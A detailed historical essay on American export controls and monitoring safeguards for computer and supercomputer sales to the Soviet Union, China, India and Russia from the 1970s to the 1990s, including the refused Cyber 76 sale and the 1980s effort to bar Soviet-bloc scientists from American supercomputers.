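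Every month Intourist would send that record, signed by IBM, to the American embassy in Moscow. It had to account for each processor's time under headings such as maintenance, program development, scheduled bookings and idling, and to show how long IBM staff had been present. If they were absent for more than a quarter of a processor's running time, IBM had to report whether the processor had been idle or doing approved work. If the US government thought more than a quarter of the running time was poorly explained, it could demand further information and closer monitoring. Once Intourist's own work filled 75% of the computer's time, monthly visits could replace the resident staff.

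For some computers, the United States asked for much more data. Daniels describes "core data dumps", detailed records of every calculation, which the embassy passed to American intelligence analysts.

Spare parts gave the seller some power after the sale. Large computers of the period broke down often, so a customer without spares would eventually be unable to use the machine. IBM would let Intourist keep no more than four months' supply after the first year, and would take back the major parts it replaced. If Intourist broke the terms, or the US government had good reason to suspect a significant diversion and got no satisfactory explanation, the government could order IBM to withdraw its staff and stop supplying parts, maintenance, training and software. There was no fine and no way to switch the computer off at once, so the penalty would have taken effect over months as parts failed.

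The task force had hoped for a simpler safeguard. Weapons calculations depend on floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers efficiently, while a booking system hardly needs it. IBM could disable it for about $50,000, but the machines would then need their own versions of every later software update, and the Soviets could restore it with a copied disc and a small wiring change. Slowing the arithmetic instead would have meant rewriting software at a cost of about $3 million. Neither option would have made sense for a weather service, even if cheap and permanent, because forecasts need floating-point arithmetic as much as weapons calculations do.

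The companies paid for this monitoring. ICL's safeguards at Serpukhov cost between £60,000 and £80,000 a year, or at most 1.6% of the sale price. West Germany's delegate to CoCom calculated that five years of monthly visits to a computer worth 4 million marks would cost 180,000 marks, or about 5% of its price. British officials complained that ten years of quarterly inspections could cancel out the whole profit. The Americans replied that safeguards were a matter of security, not cost. IBM also disliked asking its employees to spy on a customer, but it eventually accepted the terms for a computer at the Kama River truck factory in March 1975.

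### What the safeguards caught and missed

The safeguards caught no known violation. Control Data told Congress in 1977 that the Soviets had always kept their agreements, and even a Pentagon report hostile to the sales alluded to the Soviets' clean record. This is some evidence that the safeguards deterred misuse, or that the Soviets had no need for it, but it would be stronger if the inspectors had been likely to detect cheating.

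The Intourist task force thought a substantial diversion of the off-line computer, which did the background work, "would stand some chance of being detected". The on-line computer, which handled bookings as they came in, was harder to watch. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had received daily lists of arriving tourists since 1961, and the new system would let it follow them much more closely. The task force could think of no safeguard against this. The KGB could choose whom to follow from the same booking records that hotels used to prepare rooms, so even a perfect log of the computer's activity would not have revealed the surveillance.

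Safeguards also did nothing about equipment that never reached its declared buyer, because an engineer in a Moscow computer room could not have seen it being smuggled or resold elsewhere. The CIA file includes a summary of 51 export-control investigations, most of them into electronic equipment. Nearly 80% had revealed illegal activity in Western Europe, where most diversions took place after goods had left the United States with a valid licence. The cases mainly involved smuggling and resale, and over half began with information from the trade.

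In other cases the government did not recognise the risk when it granted the licence. In 1970 it let an American manufacturer export five systems for finding oil with seismic waves. Their processors could also help track submarines. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later judged the government's control of this technology deficient.

J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments led the hostile Pentagon study, published in February 1976. The Bucy report pointed out that reporting a violation would endanger the seller's business and perhaps its staff, who had no diplomatic protection. This is a serious weakness in any system where the supplier is also the inspector. The embassy reports and data dumps reduced it somewhat, because people outside the company could check the records.

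The White House could also make political exceptions to the safeguards. The 1974 memorandum required the same treatment for China and the Soviet Union. In October 1976 the White House approved the sale of a Control Data computer to China on terms that it acknowledged did not meet the safeguards requirements. The secretary of state considered the sale good for foreign policy, and the secretary of defense thought special conditions would keep the military risk acceptable.

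### The Cyber 76

The Soviet weather service's Hydrometeorological Center in Moscow had a good claim to a better computer. Moscow, Washington and Melbourne were the three main centres of the World Weather Watch, a United Nations network in which about 150 countries share observations. The Moscow centre had a single BESM-6, the most powerful Soviet computer, which gave it about a sixteenth of the computing power of the regional centre in Montreal. The US weather agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), found that Soviet forecasts were consistently worse than American ones, and mainly blamed the lack of a large enough computer.

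The Soviets spent three years trying to buy a $13 million Cyber 76, according to Time. Control Data applied for a licence in August 1975, although the machine was far beyond anything the United States had approved. Daniels gives its processing data rate as 723.5 million bits a second, more than 22 times the limit in the 1974 memorandum.

To win approval, Control Data offered stricter monitoring than any earlier seller. An engineer and a systems analyst from the company would live in Moscow, and the analyst would hold the only copy of the source code for the computer's custom operating system. If anyone tried to run the computer with different system software, it would stop and record the attempt. The company also proposed to monitor the computer continuously from a terminal in the United States.

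In January 1976 the government asked the National Bureau of Standards to assemble experts from several agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA and NASA. The 26 experts reported in June that no safeguard for this computer was both technically workable and affordable, and they unanimously recommended refusal. They worried mainly that the Soviets could run secret calculations in bursts of 100 milliseconds, too short to detect, that together could produce something of military value.

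Control Data replied that ten hours of secret work a month, done in bursts of a tenth of a second, would take 12,000 bursts a day, which its records would easily reveal. It estimated that "nuclear work" needed 450 hours of computing time, which would take nearly four years at ten hours a month. The company also argued that any work small enough to go unnoticed could be run on a BESM-6 anyway.

This was a good answer to the claim about bursts, but it depended on secret work appearing in the log as thousands of separate jobs. A programmer could hide a weapons calculation inside a long forecasting program. Control Data's special operating system would block unauthorised system software, but it could not identify what an authorised program was calculating. To find a hidden calculation, somebody would have had to read the Soviet forecasting code and check every change to it.

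The old 25% rule would have been far too generous for this machine. A quarter of its time is about 180 hours a month, enough to finish the 450-hour job in two and a half months. Even 5% would have been enough to finish it in about a year. The table shows how the rule's effect depended on the computer's size. Its last column gives the share of each computer that would match a whole BESM-6, using Daniels's figures for all the machines.

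| Buyer and computer | PDR (million bits a second) | US decision | Share equal to one BESM-6 (PDR 13) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serpukhov, ICL 1906A | 44 | Approved 1971 | 30% |
| Kama truck factory, IBM 370/158 | 44 | Approved 1975 | 30% |
| Intourist, two IBM 370/158s | 88 | Refused 1975 | 15% |
| Intourist, IBM 370/145 | 24.5 | Approved 1976 | 53% |
| Weather service, Cyber 76 | 723.5 | Refused 1977 | 2% |

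Someone who secretly took a quarter of the capacity of a machine the United States approved would have gained less than the equivalent of one Soviet-built computer. A quarter of either system it refused was worth more than that, and a quarter of the Cyber 76 was worth about 14 BESM-6s. Officials may never have made this calculation, but it suggests that the experts had a better reason to change their minds than the worsening political mood, which Daniels stresses and which certainly mattered too. PDR is a crude measure, and the comparison with Montreal implies that the whole Cyber was worth only about 16 BESM-6s. Even then, a quarter of it would have been worth four.

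The arguments for the sale were scientific and commercial. NOAA expected better Soviet data, including data from two weather satellites, to improve American forecasts. Control Data said the order would support nearly 600 jobs for a year, and expected communist countries to buy $8 billion to $10 billion worth of American computers over ten years. It warned that Japan and West Germany would take the business if the United States refused. Time doubted that the market was so promising, because Moscow was short of hard currency and was investing heavily in its own computers.

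Opponents of the sale pointed out that the US military used the Cyber 76 for nuclear weapons design, missile tracking and codebreaking. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to analyse satellite data and reports on Soviet submarines. Some also feared that Soviet engineers would learn from the machine. They were struggling with the BESM-10, a computer meant to reach 15 million operations a second, and one Western expert told *Time* that they would surely get useful ideas from a Cyber. Costick (1977) attacked the sale in a June paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

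President Carter at first favoured the sale but came to doubt it, and on 23 June 1977 the Commerce Department refused the licence. The most prominent case of the 1970s therefore contradicts the popular account of the precedent, in which Moscow could have computers for weather forecasting but not for weapons.

The refusal was reasonable given what the experts knew. Even if the weather service was a real forecasting centre that kept the machine busy with legitimate work, a few per cent of the machine's time would have been valuable if diverted to other uses. But the refusal also left the World Weather Watch with a main centre that could not do its job properly.

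### Control Data's dispute with the Pentagon

By the time of the refusal, Control Data had been arguing with the Pentagon about communist markets for more than a year. In a note prepared for a March 1976 meeting with defence officials, the company's chief executive, William Norris, complained that their inconsistent reviews of export applications were creating an "adversarial" relationship with industry, according to Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021). The Pentagon's attitude had hardened after Donald Rumsfeld became defence secretary in November 1975.

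Control Data wanted to do more in eastern Europe than sell computers, so it licensed communist countries to make its disk drives and printers and opened a joint company in Romania. Part of the plan was to make those countries depend on Control Data by discouraging them from designing their own equipment. They would then sell their surplus output in developing countries and pay the company in dollars.

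The Bucy report gave the Pentagon an argument against such sales. It held that the most valuable thing the United States could lose was knowledge of design and manufacturing, because engineers would keep what they had learned even after machines broke down or ran out of parts. It considered large computers a danger whatever their use, because they trained programmers and technicians. Control Data replied that a computer was an application of technology, "rather than technology itself". Bucy told the Senate in 1977 that, by his own definition, the Cyber 76 sale would be a sale of know-how.

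The Soviet experience partly supports both sides. According to michalbrennek, the programmers who wrote a Fortran system for the BESM-6 had to make it compatible with programs for Dubna's CDC 1604A. The American machine influenced Soviet software and gave Soviet scientists useful experience, but using it did not teach them to make its parts. *Time* reported that Soviet factories could fit at most 2,000 components on a chip, while American factories managed 10,000 to 50,000. The Ryad computers copied IBM's 360 series and still lagged years behind. For manufacturing, Bucy's emphasis on production methods was more convincing than the report's objection to selling finished computers.

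The Pentagon won most of the argument. It adopted Bucy's recommendations in August 1977, and Congress put some of them into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Control Data's plans also failed partly for reasons unrelated to export controls. Its Romanian venture lost money, and Romania had mainly wanted a powerful computer to help it look for oil. At home, corruption cases and heavy debts weakened the company.

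The United States had also begun using export licences to punish Soviet conduct unrelated to computers. After Soviet courts sentenced several dissidents in 1978, Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry computer to the news agency Tass, according to Time's *Is trade a good weapon?*. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1980 that computer safeguards "are not effective". By then, sales of large computers had stopped. Soviet researchers' access to supercomputers in the West became a separate dispute in the 1980s.

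### Six computers for reactor safety

The next big sale came as the Soviet threat receded. In May 1990 President Bush proposed relaxing many restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet Union and its allies, and in June CoCom's members agreed to lift many of them, as the Heritage Foundation recorded at the time.

Control Data applied in November 1989 to sell the Soviets six Cyber 960 mainframes for $32 million, and received the licence in August 1990. The company said they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*. The Soviets would use them to study the safety of civilian nuclear power stations, four years after the Chernobyl disaster.

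Reactor studies are closer to weapons work than weather forecasting is, because reactors and weapons both involve neutrons, heat and moving fluids. The intended use was therefore no safer than in 1977, but Western governments had become less afraid of the Soviet Union and had good reason to fear another accident at one of its reactors. Computers had also improved, and a machine that would have been extraordinary in 1977 was well behind the fastest American supercomputers by 1990.

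## Soviet scientists at American supercomputers, and the effort to bar them

A Soviet scientist could use an American supercomputer without importing one, by visiting a research centre that had a machine or by sending the centre a program to run. No American policy prevented this in the late 1970s, but from 1984 the Reagan administration tried to stop it. The dispute resembles today's argument over cloud computing more closely than the sales to Soviet institutes do, because it concerned the use of computers that stayed in the West.

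### Vladimir Alexandrov and the Cray-1A

Vladimir Alexandrov modelled the climate at the computing centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow. His field needed faster computers than the Soviet Union could make, and *Modelling the future* (Doose, 2022) treats the lack of them as a major influence on Soviet climate science. In May 1978 Alexandrov came to the United States under an agreement on environmental research. He spent two weeks at Oregon State University studying a fairly simple model of the global atmosphere, then seven months at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, where he learned to use a Cray-1A.

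Vladimir Alexandrov used NCAR's supercomputers for more than 120 hours, a programmer there told the journalist Revkin (1986) for *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov*. NCAR's scientists said they had supervised him throughout and had seen him run only a primitive atmospheric model. None of the more than 20 American colleagues interviewed for the article had evidence of anything illegal or covert. The FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon still questioned his colleagues regularly. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Alexandrov had apparently studied the hot gas that forms around a projectile entering the atmosphere before he turned to climate, and he often travelled without an escort, a rare privilege for a Soviet scientist.

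In 1980 he returned to Oregon State for six months and used one of NCAR's Crays remotely. He sent his programs to Colorado, where staff ran them and sent back the results. He never used a supercomputer again. The visa for his last American visit, in January 1985, barred him from direct or indirect access to one, which ruled out even the 1980 arrangement. By then he was the main Soviet spokesman on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. On 31 March 1985 he disappeared in Madrid on his way home from a conference, and his fate remains unknown.

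The Pentagon worried that 120 hours was enough for serious military work. Revkin equates that time to 30 trillion arithmetic operations, or about 70 million a second. The BESM-6, the computer Alexandrov normally used in Moscow, performed roughly a million a second, so it would have needed most of a year to do the same work. Revkin also reports that a model that ran for 48 hours on the BESM-6 took six minutes on the Cray. At that ratio, 480 to one, the BESM-6 would have needed six and a half years. The two estimates may differ because the Soviet machine's small memory would have slowed a large model badly.

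If a Cyber 76 could do the work of 16 BESM-6s, Control Data's 450 hours of "nuclear work" on it would have taken one BESM-6 about ten months. Alexandrov therefore probably had enough time for a weapons calculation. But a Soviet weapons laboratory could have done the same amount of computing at home, in secret, by setting aside one BESM-6 for that long.

### The agreement with Japan

The campaign for a ban began with export policy. On 16 March 1984 a committee of American departments and agencies decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. According to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, the two governments agreed to allow sales abroad only if the buyer kept citizens of the countries on CoCom's list, including China, away from the machine. West Germany accepted similar terms. The arrangement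 was secret, and Japan applied it at home too, refusing about three dozen visa applications.

The United States had no such rule at home. When Japan asked about this, American negotiators said they were reviewing the matter and planned to act soon. By August 1985 officials feared that Japan and West Germany would stop cooperating if American centres kept admitting the people whom foreign buyers had to turn away. The ban was thus partly a promise to allies, which helps explain why officials pressed for it without a known case of misuse.

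They had 65 machines to consider, leaving aside the Defense Department's own.

| Owner of American-made supercomputers in the US | Number | Rule under discussion in August 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies | 29 | No access |
| Universities | 6 | No access, no access with exceptions, or supervised use |
| Private companies | 30 | The same three options |

Officials proposed to enforce a complete ban mainly through visas. It would need little paperwork and affect few people, but it would stop harmless research and might provoke Moscow to restrict American scientists. The second option, case-by-case exceptions, would please universities but create work for the government. Under the third, centre managers would screen a visitor's programs and monitor their use, much as NCAR had done with Alexandrov. Officials objected that foreign buyers could not be held to a total ban if American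 centres allowed such monitored use.

Besides restricting visitors, a draft policy for government machines would also have denied passwords to non-resident citizens of the listed countries and forbidden deliberate connections to networks with subscribers there. At the August meeting, every agency supported a strict ban on government machines except the White House science office and the Department of Energy, which said that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts were not well developed. The Energy Department ran the laboratories that designed America's nuclear weapons, so its hesitation casts some doubt on the claim that the danger was obvious, although it had only asked for time to hear the evidence.

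### The university centres

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, announced in early 1985 that it would spend $200 million on supercomputer centres at four universities. The centres were meant to give thousands of researchers access to machines that few academics had been able to use. The foundation then sent the universities contracts that barred citizens of the Warsaw Pact countries and China.

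That July, Sanger (1985) reported in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* that Cornell, Princeton and Illinois had refused the clause. The foundation then offered new wording committing each centre to follow whatever national policy the government adopted. San Diego and the consortium that ran the centre near Princeton accepted it, though the consortium reserved the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell objected even to this, and the foundation dropped the requirement for them, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* (1985). The exemption made little practical difference, because the foundation's lawyer said the foundation would have to enforce any policy the president signed.

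Universities had refused this kind of work before. In 1982 the State Department asked Stanford to restrict what a Soviet robotics expert could do on campus. Stanford declined to follow him around and cancelled his visit (Sanger, 1985, *Curb on Campus Computers*). In 1985, by contrast, the government wanted a general rule for equipment that did no secret work. The council of the American Physical Society called this "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom". Its public affairs director, Robert Park, later asked whether the government would also choose who could use the hundreds of other laboratory instruments that American firms could not sell to the Soviet bloc.

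The foundation's legal position was weaker than its contract suggested. One of its lawyers, Arthur Kusinski, told *Physics Today* that the federal government could do little beyond refusing or limiting visas if a university supercomputer received no government money. Export law controlled the sale of the machine, and the contract clause depended on the grant.

### Could a visitor hide military work?

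Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's export-control office, argued that a country which refused to sell its rival a computer but let the rival's scientists come and use one had "lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop". He had a fair point about consistency, but some hours of supervised use are worth much less than owning the machine. Officials worried mainly about aerodynamics, nuclear weapons and codebreaking, but they also distrusted apparently civilian research. Donald Goldstein, another Pentagon official, saw an "obvious spillover" between modelling nuclear winter and predicting the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target.

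The Pentagon was not entirely consistent in its treatment of nuclear winter. In March 1985 it criticised Alexandrov's published study for relying on an obsolete model borrowed from the United States, but it did not want him to use the sort of computer that a better model would have needed.

Scientists gave several reasons why the Soviet Union would not design weapons on American supercomputers. A weapons-design program takes months to adapt to an unfamiliar machine. Supercomputer time was scarce, and heavy use would attract attention. Above all, the Soviet Union would be showing its military work to its main opponent. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a later congressional study, adds that simulating a nuclear explosion takes data and programs derived partly from real tests, which states guard closely. The Soviet Union had such data and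 could have made good use of a faster computer, but it would have had to load some of its best-kept secrets onto an American machine.

This argument is strong for a complete weapons design but weaker for smaller pieces of work. A calculation of how a shock wave moves through air need not reveal which weapon it concerns. Visitors could also learn programming methods useful at home, which intelligence officials feared too, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* (1985). Records of computer time would not show this learning.

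The officials who wanted a ban accepted part of the scientists' case. Their options paper noted general agreement that visitors were unlikely to do direct military work if they thought somebody was monitoring them. The officials described unmonitored access as the danger.

Erich Bloch, the NSF's director, built a counter-proposal on that point. In a letter of 27 September 1985 he offered the following controls at the new centres:

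- Staff would watch the machines around the clock in locked rooms, and only the contractors would hold the maintenance manuals.
- Most time would go to projects that other scientists had reviewed, and users would have to keep to the work they had described.
- The centres would record use by the millisecond and report it to the foundation and to the head of each project.
- Intelligence agencies could see the names of all users.

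Soviet-bloc students could have short sessions under a teacher's supervision. Bloch thought break-ins were a minor risk and misuse by authorised people was the larger one. He expected that anyone who used much more computer time than their results justified would be caught or be given no more.

Neither Bloch's plan nor the monitoring proposed for the Cyber 76 in Moscow could show what a program was calculating. Bloch's plan was still better, because the visitor worked among American specialists who could question the results, and the centre could end access the same day. NCAR had watched Alexandrov in roughly this way. His colleagues' confidence in him is decent evidence about him, though nobody had asked them to search his code for a second purpose.

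John Connolly, who ran the foundation's computing office, had the State Department check 700 lead researchers against the proposed ban. It would have covered two of them, both Czech, and Connolly called it "at most" a 1% problem. The check left out students and junior members of research teams, so the true share may have been higher, and a security official would reply that one spy is enough. Still, the low count suggests that the foundation could have examined each case individually, though Bryen doubted that the government could manage exceptions "in any meaningful way".

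### Commercial machines and remote users

A rule for campuses would not have covered the commercial centres. Companies such as Boeing and United Computing sold supercomputer time to customers who connected by telephone line, and the companies could not see what those customers were running. Kusinski called this a "loophole" that any policy would have to close. The State Department counted only two private machines whose owners leased time to any customer, but two Crays or Cybers would have been enough for one weapons project. Its officials noted that such firms knew less about their customers than a university knew about its visitors.

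Visa controls would have done little to stop remote use, because a customer with a telephone line did not have to cross a border. A Western company could also have rented computer time on behalf of someone else. Officials asked supercomputer owners to protect remote terminals voluntarily, but the NSF replied that there were far too many terminals. It suggested improving security on the smaller computers through which users reached the supercomputer, and the committee sent the question back for more work.

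Howard Greyber, a physicist at the Defense Department, reported in *Supercomputer access* (Physics Today, 1986) that the Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeev had asked for a satellite link between an American supercomputer and the Soviet Union, for basic research. Greyber thought the request audacious and wanted to bar all hands-on use. But he would have let an American run an interesting Soviet calculation, which is close to what NCAR did for Alexandrov in 1980.

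### What became of the ban

It is unclear whether President Reagan ever signed a general ban. In February 1986 a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Big Brother Wins Another*, concluded that the government had "apparently won" against the universities. But that May the Pentagon's head of research, Donald Hicks, publicly doubted that a ban without exceptions was needed, so at least the details were probably still undecided.

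The question was still unresolved three years later, when planners wanted a national network to connect thousands of researchers to America's largest computers. Asked whether Soviet researchers could join, a State Department official answered, "We need to look at the implications", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Open Exchange of Information vs. Security Concerns*. A clear ban would have made the question easy to answer. The government probably relied on individual visas and clauses in export licences instead. If so, the restrictions did not lapse on a single date.

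The NSF now restricts who can use ACCESS, a programme that shares research computers among American scientists. The updated policy (ACCESS, 2025) excludes people associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on several government lists, including the Entity List. Most of these lists name organisations, whereas the 1985 contract clause excluded people by citizenship.

The agreement with Japan lasted longer than the argument over the universities, and its purpose changed. The two governments amended it in 1986, 1990 and 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as an effort to stop the spread of weapons to non-communist countries. That description fits the agreement's later years better than it fits the 1985 papers, which emphasised Soviet-bloc users. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* reported that by June 1991 the White House was justifying tighter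 rules by the risk that supercomputers would help countries develop nuclear weapons and missiles. At the time, the rules applied to machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. In 1993 the United States raised its limit under the agreement to 2 billion without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1.5 billion.

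## Supercomputers for weather services but not for weapons laboratories, 1987–1998

The United States refused the Soviet weather service a supercomputer in 1977, but from 1987 it approved supercomputers for weather services in India and China. In 1996 it turned down requests from Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. These later decisions fit the popular rule that supercomputers could be exported for weather forecasting but not for weapons work much better than American dealings with the Soviet Union do. The rule was hard to enforce because by the mid-1990s a laboratory could get a fast computer through a dealer or build one from ordinary parts.

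### India's monsoon computer

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, which waters its crops but can cause deadly floods. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, by which time over six of the ten days had passed. American officials worried that the technology might reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India might use it for weapons.

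After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards. The United States had reportedly stopped insisting that Americans operate the machine or make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. The two governments signed the deal in October 1987. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987) records that the Indian government told parliament the two models used identical processors. Washington had limited India's computing capacity, but Indian engineers could still examine the same technology.

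India dedicated the Cray on 25 March 1989, according to the NCMRWF, the forecasting centre that received it. According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, the machine stayed under direct American security until 1994. The United States therefore seems to have kept more control on site than the 1986 reports suggested.

Under American regulations of the early 1990s, the Supercomputer Safeguards Plan covered machines capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) divides the plan's measures into hard controls, which prevent misuse, and soft controls, which only detect it. The hard controls included requirements that the operator keep out citizens of restricted countries, run only approved applications and not connect the machine to networks or remote terminals. The soft controls included daily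 inspection of usage logs and a record of how each program ran.

The safeguards in Delhi apparently stopped at least one attempt at military use. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) cites an Indian newspaper report about scientists who wanted to use the weather service's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but were denied access. This is better evidence that the safeguards worked than the clean record of the Soviet sales, because someone sought a forbidden use and was stopped. But these scientists asked openly, and a missile calculation disguised as weather research would have been harder to stop.

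### The cancelled sale to Bangalore

Cray also built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missile work, and India gave up in December 1992. The machine stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test replacement parts. The institute's purchase was harder to approve than the weather centre's. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) calls the institute a key missile research site, and a research institute has many users with changing projects, whereas a forecasting centre runs much the same programs every day.

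India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that a PARAM cost $350,000 and that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. This probably overstates the PARAM's power, since linked computers often run much slower than their theoretical speed. Martin and Raghuram quote an engineer who helped adapt the Delhi centre's weather program for the PARAM and found that it "did not give exact results". The engineer later worked for Cray's owner, and the PARAM's developers said it had met its benchmarks. But India's atomic research centre, which had built parallel computers of its own, also wanted a Cray for high-speed jobs.

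Americans disagreed about the cancelled sale. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which campaigned against such exports, said India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) reports the view that the delay had also held back covert Indian work on nuclear weapons. Cray replied that Washington had created a competitor, and India could use a PARAM for nuclear work without any American conditions.

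The delay was fairly short. In 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the same institute, according to officials cited by *The Washington Post*. The United States had kept a powerful American machine out of Bangalore for about six years, but it had also lost the chance to monitor one there.

### China's weather service

In January 1993, five days before he left office, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of a Cray M92 supercomputer to China for weather forecasting. TIME reported that the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had all objected. The machine could perform 650 million calculations a second. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Choice Signals Pressure for Rights in China* put the price at $2 million.

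President Clinton could have stopped the sale, but that November he planned to announce an agreement in principle to sell China's weather service a $10 million Cray, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Executives Press Clinton to Smooth U.S.-China Ties*. The price suggests a larger system than the one Bush had approved. Clinton meant it as a goodwill gesture before a meeting with President Jiang Zemin. Three months earlier, the United States had imposed sanctions on China for selling missile parts to Pakistan. China accepted what an official called an "unprecedented security regime" with continuous monitoring, though the official would not say how it would work. Japan and several European governments still had to consent.

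The CIA reported in *China* (August 1994) that work related to nuclear weapons had already taken place on another computer at the Beijing weather centre, a Chinese-built Galaxy-II that the centre had used since October 1993. Forecasting took at least four to six hours a day, leaving up to 20 hours for other work. The CIA thought weapons researchers were most likely testing programs there before their own Galaxy-II arrived. It considered design work possible but less likely, because other researchers, including foreigners, might notice.

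The CIA was still discussing a Cray at the centre as a possibility. It expected that a diverted Cray would help the weapons researchers much more than the Galaxy-II, and that safeguards "could detect but not prevent" the diversion. The episode weakens the assumption behind every weather sale that a real forecasting centre will keep its computers for forecasting, since weapons researchers may borrow them if the state also has a weapons programme.

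IBM later supplied the Chinese weather service with several supercomputers. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM engineer, told The Next Platform that the US government required an American citizen to check the job logs. Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the government. He never found anything suspicious. But the logs recorded only the name of each program and how long it ran, not what it calculated, and Christidis pointed out that nobody would give a nuclear weapons program a revealing name. Such checks probably work better at a weather service than almost anywhere else, because its largest jobs run on a schedule and an unfamiliar one stands out.

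The United States set stricter conditions for a Cray SV1 at the Hong Kong Observatory. Tech Monitor reported that the machine was under camera surveillance around the clock and that only a few officers with security clearance could use it, which excluded Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster.

### Russia's weather service and weapons laboratories

Russia's weather service, Rosgidromet, confirmed that it had bought two computers from Cray Research, according to The Moscow Times' *Weather With a Cray*. It expected to pay with a loan from the US government's Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. The purchase was probably made between the Soviet collapse and 1996, when Silicon Graphics took over Cray Research. The licence and any safeguards remain unclear. Rosgidromet had a signed contract, but that does not prove the computers arrived. The sale is therefore weaker evidence for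 the popular rule than the Indian sale is.

The refusals to Russia's weapons laboratories are much better documented. Russia designed its nuclear warheads mainly at two closed sites, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16. In November 1995 Convex, a subsidiary of Hewlett-Packard, applied to send computers to both. It later withdrew two applications and redirected the third machine to an institute in Moscow. IBM also applied to supply Arzamas-16. The declared purposes were environmental modelling and nuclear safety.

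Convex also proposed to sell a much faster machine, capable of 35,000 MTOPS. In September 1996 the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to the US energy secretary that the machine would be used to "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal. A reliability test checks that a weapon will explode with its intended force, and the US Energy Department had assured Congress that its cooperation with Russia excluded such work. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that the letter also made the other sales harder to approve.

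In October the White House told the Commerce Department not to approve the applications. Commerce returned them, saying that it could not get enough information about how Russia would use the computers. The decision reflected the computers' declared purpose as well as their speed. IBM's machine ran at 780 MTOPS, well below the limits then in force, but American experts feared that the laboratory could raise it to 7,000 or more by adding processors. Convex had offered to adopt a security plan, as the weather services had. But monitoring can only confirm that a buyer is using a computer for its declared purpose, and Mikhailov had said that the purpose was military.

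### Silicon Graphics and IBM

The laboratories got American computers anyway. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) describes Mikhailov's announcement on 13 January 1997 that his ministry had acquired four computers from Silicon Graphics and an IBM system. Silicon Graphics had shipped its machines, worth $650,000, to Chelyabinsk-70 in September 1996, a month before the White House refused to allow the other exports. A European middleman had reportedly arranged the $7 million IBM sale.

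Silicon Graphics had no licence for its sale to the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. It said the institute had promised to use the machines to model radioactive water pollution and was not on the government's list of denied parties. The company's chief executive, Edward McCracken, said it had been naive not to realise that the institute was Chelyabinsk-70. This was a poor excuse, because a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters gave the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. Johnston adds that the institute's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives.

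American rules had made the mistake easy, because a company could sell Russia a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence if it made sure that the buyer and the use were civilian. The seller, who stood to gain from the sale, decided whether the government would examine it. Milhollin called this a "dishonor system" and said the sales would probably have stayed secret if Mikhailov had not boasted about them.

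China benefited from the same rule. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* reports that Silicon Graphics had sold the Chinese Academy of Sciences a computer about twice as powerful as the Russian ones, also without a licence. The academy did civilian science but also helped develop China's long-range missiles, so a buyer's name did not always show whether the buyer was civilian.

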